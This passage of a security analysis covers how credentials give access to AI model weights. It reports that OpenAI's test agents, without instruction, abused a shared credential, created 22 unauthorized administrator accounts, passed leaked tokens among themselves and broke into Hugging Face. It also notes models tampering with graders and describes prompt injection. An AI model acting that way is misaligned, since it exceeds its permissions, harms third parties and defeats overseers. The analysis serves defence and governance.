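LiteLLM has confirmed both of its compromises. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the first compromise. Five days after the October release, Martin found no affected organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach, though many companies may still have been checking their logs.

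A separate campaign in May 2026 reached the developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM's notice on the Mistral AI attack (2026) lists Mistral's official Python package among more than 170 altered packages. Customers use this package to send requests to Mistral's models, so altering it put their machines at risk. The alteration doesn't by itself show that anyone accessed Mistral's weights.

None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights or suggests that the attackers were looking for them. In October, the attacker seemed more interested in running AI models at other people's expense, which requires only a working account. But a thief who wants weights could use the same kind of access, and may not learn what a credential can read until after stealing it.

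### Storage links and tokens in public code

Two discoveries from 2023 show how widely credentials for AI storage had spread. In one, Microsoft's AI researchers had put training material on GitHub with a link to open-source models in Azure storage. Azure lets customers create links that contain their own permissions and expiry date, and this link gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models. Wiz found the link and disclosed the case with Microsoft in September 2023.

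The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so anyone who found it could have tampered with the models Microsoft was offering for download. It had been public since July 2020 and was set to expire in 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz's report and said it had exposed no customer data.

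Microsoft's administrators had no central list of links like this one, because anyone with the storage account's key can create one on their own computer, and Azure doesn't record it. To cancel one link, an administrator has to replace the key, which also cancels every other link made with it. An auditor could have listed the people who could read the key, but not the links they had made or the people who had received them.

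Later in 2023, the company Lasso Security searched public code for tokens to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. It found 1,681 that still worked, belonging to users at 723 organisations. Of these, 655 could change files as well as read them, and 77 of those could change files belonging to organisations. Lasso said the tokens gave it full control over the repositories of the language models BLOOM, Pythia and Meta's Llama 2.

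These models' developers had already released the weights, so the main danger was that someone could replace them with altered versions. Lasso also reported access to more than 10,000 private models. A read-only token would have been enough to steal those.

In November 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. It found working secrets from 65 percent of the companies it examined. One company had leaked a Hugging Face token that could have given access to about 1,000 private models. Nearly half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies reached nobody or got no reply, so some of the secrets may have stayed valid after Wiz found them.

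Lasso counted tokens and Wiz counted companies with at least one leak, so the two searches don't show whether the problem has grown. Wiz's figure also doesn't show how many of the leaked secrets could read a company's most valuable models. But it comes from searching code rather than asking managers how secure they feel. AI agents used such exposed tokens in the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

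### Why copied tokens don't appear in the count

Two auditors with the same permission records and the same definition of control should find the same control paths. But they may not be able to tell who holds a copied token, because copying it changes no permission and may leave no record. If an engineer in the earlier worked example publishes the copier's key for 20 minutes and then deletes it, the effective human count stays at 75, but the number of people who can actually reach the weights may be 75, 76 or several hundred.

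LiteLLM's October incident had elements of both kinds. In May, a careful review could have found a control path, because LiteLLM's agent platform held the owner's GitHub token and anyone who controlled the platform could therefore alter releases. But a review of permissions could not have found the stranger who had copied the platform's master key.

A security team can still estimate the minimum and maximum number of people who have a copy of the key. Logs can provide a minimum, for example if two unfamiliar networks use the key at the same time. The maximum is everyone who could have read the key where it was stored. If an engineer leaves it in a folder open to 200 employees, that is 200 people, unless one of them passes it on. If the engineer publishes it, there is no useful maximum, which is why CISA and Aqua told organisations to treat all exposed secrets as stolen.

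The maximum also depends on how long the credential lasts, because anyone who could have obtained it while it was valid may still have a copy. For a token that lasts an hour, the maximum includes only people who had access in the past hour, usually the same people as today's controllers, but for a key created three years ago and never replaced, it includes everyone who has had access since then, including former employees. In the earlier on-call example, all 12 engineers could still have copies of a permanent key they read during their turns.

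A developer could therefore publish, beside its effective human count, the number of credentials that can lead to the weights and that it knows have been exposed but hasn't yet revoked. This number should be zero. At a company that tracked it, a key like LiteLLM's would have kept it above zero from May until October, and somebody would have had to explain why. The number would still omit leaks that nobody had noticed.

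### What short lifetimes, binding and rotation can fix

Companies have three main ways to make a copied credential less useful. They can give it a short lifetime, bind it to one machine so that it won't work elsewhere, or rotate it, which means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. The table shows what each does in different situations.

| Situation | Short lifetime | Binding to a machine | Rotation |
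|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a copy months later | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the company replaced that credential in time |
| A thief uses a copy within minutes | Doesn't stop it | Stops it on other machines | Usually too late |
| An intruder controls the program | The program keeps getting new tokens | The requests come from the right machine | The program receives the new credential too |
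| A thief already has the weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |

#### Short lifetimes

An intruder used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after it leaked, which would have been impossible if the key had expired after a day. Short lifetimes limited the damage from the tj-actions leak, since most of the leaked tokens expired within a day. They are less effective against software that steals a token and uses it immediately.

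A short token lifetime can work with a limit on outgoing data. At one gigabit per second, a thief with a one-hour token could copy about 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of a two-terabyte model. At ten gigabits per second, the thief could copy the whole model in under half an hour. The calculation assumes that the storage system stops the transfer when the token expires and that the thief can't get another one.

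After LiteLLM was compromised in March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace its stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones that the pipeline would obtain for each release. That addresses the March attack, in which the intruder stole a credential and published from elsewhere. An attack like the second compromise, in October, would still be possible, because that intruder made the pipeline itself publish the altered version and so didn't need to steal its publishing credential.

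#### Binding

A company can bind a token to a machine with a private cryptographic key that never leaves the machine's hardware. A program using the token either signs each request with that key or uses the key to prove its identity when it connects, and the storage system checks that the key matches the token. Someone who copies only the token can't use it. Two published standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, support this, but both the program and the storage system have to implement them. Google Cloud's warning that anyone with a copy of its access tokens can use them applies to tokens without this protection.

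Kubernetes calls a service account token "bound" if it stops working when a particular program ends. While that program is running, someone elsewhere can use a copy of the token unless another control stops them. A security team that reads "bound" in a configuration file could easily assume it has more protection than it does.

Restricting a token to approved network locations, as Anthropic reportedly does for some privileged operations, is simpler and gives part of the same benefit. However, it doesn't stop a thief who has taken over another machine on the approved network. LiteLLM's original release rule, which required approval from a physical device in its office, was a stronger form of binding. A thief with copied tokens could have started a release, but would have needed either the device to approve it or the owner's token to remove the rule.

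Binding eval-reader's token to the evaluation machines would stop copies from working elsewhere, but wouldn't affect the 60 engineers who can edit the evaluation script. Binding the token can therefore make the effective human count more accurate without reducing it, because it cuts off access for people the count leaves out.

#### Rotation

When a leaked credential would otherwise keep working, rotation is the only one of the three that a company can still apply. It depends on people finding and revoking every affected credential. Aqua's team missed some, and LiteLLM never revoked the key it had identified.

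Replacing a credential without revoking the old one leaves both working. A team may do this on purpose for a few days to avoid an outage, then forget to revoke the old one. The team also has to remove any intruder before issuing the new credential. If an intruder still controls a machine that receives it, they can copy it as soon as it arrives.

Scheduled rotation helps with leaks that nobody notices. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and revokes the old one, a leaked copy works for at most 90 days, and for 45 days on average if leaks are equally likely on any day. Rotation on that schedule would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, but it is too slow to stop an attacker who tests stolen credentials within hours.

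To rotate everything after an incident, a team needs a list of the credentials that the affected machines could read, the systems that accept them and the people who can replace them at short notice. Some platforms can't supply the whole list, as Microsoft found with its storage links. The team then has to replace the key that signed the links, even if this breaks links that other people still use.

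## AI agents using machine credentials: the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The intruders in the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks came from outside the companies whose credentials they used. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems, although nobody had told them to. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Like any other program, an agent needs credentials, but its developers can't predict everything it will do with them.

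OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant the agents to solve each task themselves, but many went looking for the answers elsewhere. Some tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

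Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, along with a long technical report.

### A shared credential and 22 new administrators

The test environments had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let agents install software from a package server in its research network. Many research workloads logged in to this server with the same credential. In May, agents began using that credential to leave notes for one another on the server. OpenAI found that they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

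An investigator can't tell from the log which workload used a shared credential, just as they can't with a copied service account key, so they have to identify the test run from other evidence.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. Such an account is more useful to an intruder than a stolen token because it can keep working after the company replaces the token. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized account on 5 July, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet.

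On 19 July, agents running a third model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server. They then gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster and reached tokens for OpenAI's secrets management service, its cloud access management service and its build platform. All three kinds of system can lead to further machine identities, because a secrets service stores other programs' credentials, an access management service controls what each account may do, and a build platform runs code under its own accounts. OpenAI reports that the agents used these credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. It doesn't list what else the tokens could give access to.

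On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. No employee had requested these accounts, and a permissions graph drawn on 25 June would not have included the ones created on 26 June.

### From one worker's account to a list of clusters

Hugging Face uses machines called workers to process the datasets that its users upload. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 workers. An agent used one worker's service account to read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. It then used that credential to list about 54 destinations.

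An agent that can list a cluster doesn't necessarily control it. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a highly privileged program in another. Even so, they went from a single worker to administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

A review of which data the worker's account could read might have missed this path, because the permission that mattered was for reading another credential. A security team could have found the path by working backward from the cluster-access tool to the accounts that could read its credentials, just as it would work backward from the weights.

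Agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Some of the credentials belonged to ordinary users. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes and posted them where other agents could find them. A request made with one of these tokens would have appeared under the name of an uninvolved user. The agent making the request might also have got the token from another agent, in which case an investigator would have had to trace the credential through at least two agents before reaching anyone at OpenAI.

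### How the companies noticed, and what happened to the checkpoints

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. From this analysis, the company learned what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but not whose system had carried out the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

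Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to its package server. A server that supplies software has little reason to make such calls, so they stood out more than an extra checkpoint read by eval-reader would.

The alert came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and activity outside that intrusion triggered it. OpenAI believes its current system, which monitors models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, though it had already received warnings in May and June.

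On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies connected the two incidents by comparing this evidence. Nobody had ordered the attack, so no log entry contained the name of a person who gave the order.

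Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't state that the agents read model weights. Neither does OpenAI's account of the intrusion or of the activity on its own systems.

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion and restricted access to their weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them with new keys. OpenAI describes these steps as part of taking the models out of use and doesn't present them as a response to a theft.

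Moving checkpoints this way can quickly reduce the number of people and programs with access. An account that had permission only on the old location loses its access when the copy there is removed, even if nobody remembered it existed. The new location starts with a short access list that a security team can check. But the team has to find every copy first. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI identified another checkpoint from the same family that was still running with little traffic.

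### Launcher, account owner or nobody

When an agent misuses a credential, a company could attribute the action to the person who launched the agent, the owner of the account it used, or nobody. Each choice is useful for a different purpose.

When counting the people who can reach the weights, it is best to attribute an agent's access to whoever launches it. An engineer who can start an agent as eval-reader can tell it to copy a checkpoint, just as an engineer who edits the evaluation script can. Both belong in the effective human count, even if they would never do it. After an incident, however, launching an agent is weak evidence of intent. OpenAI calls its agents' actions unintended, and an employee who starts a test doesn't choose each of the thousands of steps that follow.

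It can also be hard to identify who launched an agent. OpenAI trains its models to start further agents and divide work among them, and a schedule can start an agent with no person present. An investigator must then trace the chain back to whoever started the first agent or set the schedule. This resembles tracing a chain of service accounts, except that the agents may have set the chain's length themselves.

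The account's owner is the right person to call when the company needs to cut off access. But the 22 administrator accounts that models created had no owner, and the owner of a credential shared by many workloads couldn't say which workload had misused it. The owner may also have no connection to the agent, as with the 14 users whose tokens had leaked.

Nobody decided on the intrusion, but someone should have stopped it. On 27 June, more than a week before the server failed, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to the right test. They knew the test was using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, and expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

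A company could therefore record who launched each agent and who owns the account it uses, and name someone with the authority to stop it. In a small team, one person might fill all three roles. If the records contain only an account name, responders may spend the first hours of an incident working out whom to ask.

#### People who write what an agent reads

Unlike an ordinary script, which does what its code specifies, an agent can change what it does because of something it reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model processes, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them. The agent is then a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

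The agents in the July incident influenced one another in a similar way. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one reason models departed from their assigned tasks. Someone who checked only who had launched an agent would have missed the messages it received from agents in other tests.

Suppose a developer gives an agent permission to read checkpoints so that it can investigate failed evaluations. Six engineers can launch the agent, and any of 300 employees, including those six, can submit the bug reports it reads. Six people can control the agent if it never follows instructions in a bug report, but as many as 300 could if it sometimes does. Testing can show that such an instruction works, but failed attempts don't prove that none will. The developer could report six as the minimum and 300 as the maximum, or give the agent no access to checkpoints while it reads text from people outside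 the team.

#### Agents that act without anyone's help

The effective human count measures how many people could reach the weights, so it doesn't cover an agent that reaches them on its own initiative. The July incident shows that a low count can leave out a real risk. Anthropic's goal of monitoring insiders "both human and AI" addresses the same problem.

Listing each combination of model, permissions and safeguards that has a path to the weights would be more useful than counting individual agents. A thousand copies of a model with the same instructions and permissions are likely to behave alike, and the number running may change every minute. Safeguards belong on the list because they can matter more than the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software in its Codex coding product could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure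 to less than one percent of its level in the research setup.

### A person's credentials or the agent's own

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a person's, and how to prove afterwards which person authorized an action. The proposed project would produce a practical guide for companies. It would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't have covered Hugging Face's side of the July incident.

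The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing partly on these responses, two NIST specialists explained in NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that many people share their own passwords and keys with agents. The specialists recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

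To see the difference, suppose that Maya, an engineer with permission to read checkpoints, asks an agent to compare two of them.

| | Agent uses Maya's credentials | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the storage log | Maya | The agent, and Maya if the system records delegation |
| Files it can open | Everything Maya can open | Only the two checkpoints, if the company limits it to the task |
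| How to cut off access | Revoke Maya's credentials, which also interrupts her own work | Disable the agent's account |
| Effect on the list of direct readers | None, so the list doesn't reveal the agent | Adds a machine identity |

If the agent uses Maya's credentials, nobody can tell from the log whether she read a checkpoint or the agent read it without her knowledge. She could be blamed for something the agent did, or blame the agent for something she did. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action even if that person denies it.

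Giving an agent its own identity makes it visible but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose Maya's team has 12 members and only she may read checkpoints. If the team creates one agent account with permission to read them, and all 12 members can launch the agent, the effective human count rises from one to 12. If each member's agent can open only what that member can open, the count stays at one. NIST recommends tying an agent to a person, and that tie therefore has to limit what the agent can do as well as put a name in the log.

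An agent with its own identity can still lose its credentials. NIST points out that companies often leave agents' keys and tokens in configuration files and logs, and says that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. It also warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. Limiting an agent's permissions offers little protection if it can reach a forgotten administrator key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

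The design of these identities is still under discussion. Booth (2026) continued NIST's series on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One session dealt with tracing delegation and interactions between agents. Flanagan also asks what such identification means for the people the agents serve, since a record that connects every action to Maya is also a detailed record of Maya's work.

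#### Asking a person to approve each step

A company can also require an agent to ask a person before it uses a sensitive permission, so that the record includes a person's decision. But NIST warns that users who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, as people sometimes do when an intruder floods their phone with login prompts. The record then shows an approval that involved no real decision. NIST mentions approving plans in advance as one alternative.

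Another safeguard is to have a second model check the requests. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. The July tests ran without it. OpenAI later applied auto-review to some of those runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This was a preliminary experiment on an incident that OpenAI already understood, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would miss a new kind of attack or raise a false alarm.

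### When a model writes or reviews the code

Agents also affect access to weights through the code they write. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct the model and review its work instead of writing every line.

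The 90 percent figure covers all of the company's contributions, so the share in the code that protects or reads weights could be higher or lower. But the growth in volume makes code review harder for any company that relies on it. An engineer who spent 30 minutes a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Reviewers have to read faster, check only some changes carefully, or get help from a model.

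Anthropic's security measures depend on two-party control and additional reviews of critical code. According to its 2025 report on those measures, Claude "assists" with routine changes, which could mean that Claude points out problems to a person who then decides, or that its approval replaces a person's. These two arrangements give very different protection against an engineer who wants to add harmful code.

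A rule that the author and one reviewer must both be involved in every change works in different ways depending on who fills those roles:

| Author | Reviewer | Fewest people needed to add harmful code on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Engineer B | Two, unless B misses it |
| A model directed by A | Engineer B | Two, unless B misses it |
| A model directed by A | Engineer A | One |
| Engineer A | A model | One, if the code gets past the model |
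| A model started by a schedule | A model | One, if that person can steer the author and the code gets past the reviewer |

In the second row, two people took part, but perhaps only B read the code. If the harmful line came from the model itself or from a prompt injection, A may have approved of the goal without noticing the line. When a person writes the code, at least one person knows what is in it before the review begins.

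The situation in the third row can occur when an agent has its own account. Software that prevents authors from approving their own changes may treat the agent as the author and Engineer A as an independent reviewer. If the agent had used A's credentials, the same software would have rejected A's approval. Giving agents separate identities, as NIST recommends, can therefore weaken a two-person rule unless the software records who directed each agent and prevents that person from reviewing the agent's work.

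The cases that Booth and colleagues propose for NIST to study include automated deployment pipelines that use AI agents. Some decisions about these pipelines concern what happens before a change is approved. On 13 July, agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code projects. This triggered the build pipeline, which ran the agents' code, although the change never became part of the product. A company that requires two approvals before accepting a change can still expose credentials if its pipeline tests proposals first, so those tests shouldn't run under an account that can be used to reach the weights.

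#### How much a reviewing model is worth

A model can read every line of every code change at any hour, and may catch mistakes a tired colleague would miss. OpenAI's experiment with auto-review suggests a model can also recognise deliberate misbehaviour, although the experiment covered agents' actions rather than code changes.

In the same investigation, OpenAI found that models in its tests sometimes tried to deceive the software grading them, for example by tampering with their outputs or printing text meant to mislead it. OpenAI saw little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers, and the tampering it observed didn't alter the logs its graders and monitors relied on. But a model that has learned to get past automated graders might also write code that gets past an automated reviewer. If the author and reviewer are copies of the same model, they may also overlook the same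 mistakes.

A person who controls the reviewing model can remove its protection. For example, an engineer who can edit the model's instructions and also submit code might tell it to ignore certain files. The team has to add such people to the graph, even if they have no permission to read a checkpoint or approve changes.

In the earlier worked example, 75 people could reach the weights alone, and another 125 committers needed one colleague's approval. If the developer let a model give that approval instead, it could still report 75, because each of the 125 would still need an approval, though no longer from a person. But if any of them could get a harmful change past the model, as many as 200 people could effectively reach the weights alone.

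The developer could instead report that 75 people need no approval and 125 need only a model's approval. A company could keep the count at 75 by having a person approve every change to the code that can reach weights, with the model as an additional check. Because code volumes are growing so quickly, it would probably have to keep that code small enough for people to read.

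## Rules that require software accounts to be listed and assigned to people

A developer has to know which software can reach its weights, and who controls that software, before it can have people review every change to the code. Electricity companies, businesses that handle payment cards and US government agencies already have to keep records about accounts that are used by software or shared by several employees. In July 2025, the EU published security measures for AI developers that cover access by both software and people.

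### The EU's measure on "required software and persons"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't specify how. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that developers can follow to show they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists the code's security measures in an appendix, which pairs each objective with a way to achieve it.

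A developer that signs the Code agrees to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store its weights. The objective is accountability for every copy, so the registry should include archives and the rearranged weights that some servers load. It doesn't have to include the accounts that can read each copy, but it still helps with counting the people who can reach the weights, because that count starts with finding every copy.

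Under a separate measure, the developer prevents unnecessary access by "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters" (the Code's term for weights). It enforces this with multi-factor authentication and checks it at least every six months. The training job, the copier and eval-reader therefore need explicit authorisation, as employees do.

"Software" could mean a program or the account it runs under. If the developer authorises the account eval-reader, the 60 engineers who can edit the evaluation script can change what the script does without changing the list. If the developer instead authorises one reviewed version of the script, as Google's system for checking jobs does, an altered script would need a new authorisation.

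Multi-factor authentication is also hard to apply to an unattended program. A developer might argue that a token and a hardware-protected key count as two factors. The developer could also use a different safeguard, because the Code lets developers replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

A platform that gives each evaluation job its own short-lived service account could create and delete thousands of accounts between two checks six months apart. Most of them would no longer exist at the second check, so the developer would have to check the platform's rules for creating accounts instead.

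#### The clauses about people

The Code also aims to reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts by "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters". It sets no maximum and doesn't specify whether an engineer who can edit eval-reader's script has such access. A developer could comply by shortening its list of named employees without changing which engineers can edit the script.

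The clause on background checks is broader. It covers employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage this access. In the earlier worked example, all 75 people who can reach the weights on their own arguably need background checks, and the developer can't find most of them without tracing who controls its machine identities. The clause may also cover the 125 committers who need one colleague's approval, depending on how one reads "reasonably".

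Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include AI models as well as people, and ask developers to isolate models so they can't copy their own weights. But the appendix doesn't require developers to record which people control each piece of authorised software.

### Which models and developers the Code covers

The safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The security measures apply throughout a model's life, including before release, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

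A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For this comparison, the Code treats each version of a model separately. Read literally, this could exempt an early checkpoint from a training run but not the finished model. The exemption also covers more models as open models improve, so a developer may be able to stop applying the Code's protections to an old model it never released.

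Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, and that Meta had refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The Commission's list later showed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but if they offer such models in the EU, the AI Act still applies to them and they have to show in some other way that their security is adequate.

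### What the AI Office can see and enforce

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company is based.

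These powers enforce the Act, and the Code is only one way to comply with it. The AI Office therefore can't fine a developer simply for missing a six-month check. But a signatory that missed the check would lose part of its evidence of adequate security. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report describes all the security measures, justifies any departures from the listed ones and explains how far the measures match guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, and the public gets at most a summary.

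The Code doesn't require developers to include the registry or the authorisation list in this report. But they must keep track of their security processes and key decisions so they can prove on request that they follow the Code. The AI Office could also use its legal powers to ask for both lists. A model used only inside the company never reaches the market, so it may never trigger a report, even if its weights are the company's most valuable.

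Signatories must give more detail after a theft. They have five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, to send an initial report on the chain of events. A developer that did not already know who controls its machine identities would have to find out in those five days or send an incomplete report.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations, which include cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the main concern was how developers prevent people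 or AI from stealing a model. A proper answer would have to cover software access, but nobody has published the questions in enough detail to show whether the AI Office asked about it.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the exemption could also weaken its authority over the period before a model's release, when jobs read checkpoints most often. The Code covers that period, but signing it is voluntary.

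Staffing also limits enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

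### Rules for power grids, card payments and government systems

Older rules from other fields are more specific about accounts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security standards for North America's high-voltage electricity grid, including *CIP-007-6*. PCI DSS 4 is the payment-card industry's standard for companies that handle card data. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues security controls for US federal systems, and its control AC-2 covers account management.

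| Rule | What the organisation lists | Who answers for a machine account | How often it reviews the list | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Places that store weights; authorised software and people | The Code doesn't require a named person | At least every six months | A description of the measures, and other records on request |
| CIP-007-6 | Types of generic account; people authorised to use shared accounts | Nobody, if the account only runs a service | No set interval | The lists or the authorisation records |
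| PCI DSS 4 | Application and system accounts, with their permissions | Management confirms that the access is still appropriate | At an interval based on the company's own risk analysis | Account permissions, the risk analysis and review results |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Allowed types of account, authorised users and each account's permissions | An account manager | At an interval the organisation chooses | Account lists with associated people, and review records |

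#### Naming the people behind shared accounts

NERC's standard requires a company to identify the individuals who have authorised access to shared accounts. The standard explains that a company can authorise access and still not know who can use a shared account, which makes it difficult to revoke access from someone who no longer needs it. This reason applies equally well to model weights.

However, NERC's guidance distinguishes shared accounts from system accounts, which run services, and says of system accounts, "No users have access to these accounts." An account like eval-reader would normally be a system account. The company would have to name 60 engineers if they logged in with a shared password, but not if they could instead edit the program that runs under the account. The definition overlooks ways to control an account without logging in to it, which matter most for weights.

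The standard also leaves out copied credentials. NERC included the word "authorized" to make clear that a company doesn't violate this requirement when someone loses a password or shares it inappropriately. The effective human count also leaves out people who use copied credentials.

NERC requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. A similar rule might have preserved the NSA's missing count of privileged users. The minimum for the event logs needed to trace a particular action is only 90 days.

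The clause on shared accounts sets no review interval. An older version of the standard required a yearly review of user accounts, according to TIBCO's *CIP-007*, a software vendor's guide. A related standard, CIP-004-7, requires companies to verify access to sensitive system information every 15 months. Texas RE's *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, guidance from a regional enforcement body, explains that a person has access only if they can obtain the information and use it. Under that definition, an engineer who can download an encrypted checkpoint but can't get the key has no access. An AI developer that adopted the definition would have to track who controls its key service as carefully as who controls its storage.

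NERC's *CIP-007-7 Technical Rationale* (2022) describes a draft successor to the standard that extends the requirements to shared infrastructure supporting the protected systems. An administrator of shared hardware may control every program running on it, including other teams' programs.

#### Reviewing the accounts that programs use

PCI DSS is more relevant to accounts like eval-reader because it has requirements specifically for accounts used by applications and systems. Each account may have only the permissions its program needs. The company must periodically review this access, correct any that is inappropriate, and have management acknowledge that the rest is still appropriate. These requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

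The standard requires companies to review employees' accounts every six months but lets them set their own interval for machine accounts, based on a documented risk analysis. This flexibility makes sense for a company with thousands of harmless service accounts. But if an account that can read a frontier model's weights is reviewed less often than employees' accounts, an auditor should ask for the reason.

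When a person logs in as one of these accounts, PCI DSS requires a documented reason, management approval and a way to attribute every action to that person. This would help an investigator who found an unexpected checkpoint read. But an engineer who edits the evaluation script never logs in as eval-reader. The standard has other requirements for reviewing custom code, but it doesn't require the company to link an account to the people who can change the code that runs under it.

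#### Assigning an account manager

NIST's control lists service accounts among its examples of account types. The organisation must assign account managers, specify who may use the system and what each account may do, and tell the managers when a user leaves or changes jobs. It must also have a process for replacing a shared account's credentials when someone leaves the group that uses it. This process would replace any permanent key that the 12 on-call engineers in the earlier example had copied.

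An account manager, like the listed owner of eval-reader, may not control what runs under the account. In the worked example, five managers could be accountable for the five machine identities. Together with the eight people who have personal permission, that makes at most 13 people, but 75 people can reach the weights acting alone.

NIST's companion guide for assessors suggests examining a list of active accounts with the person associated with each, which is the right starting point for an auditor of model weights. The auditor would then have to find out who else can make each account act, which none of the four rules directly covers.

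### California and New York

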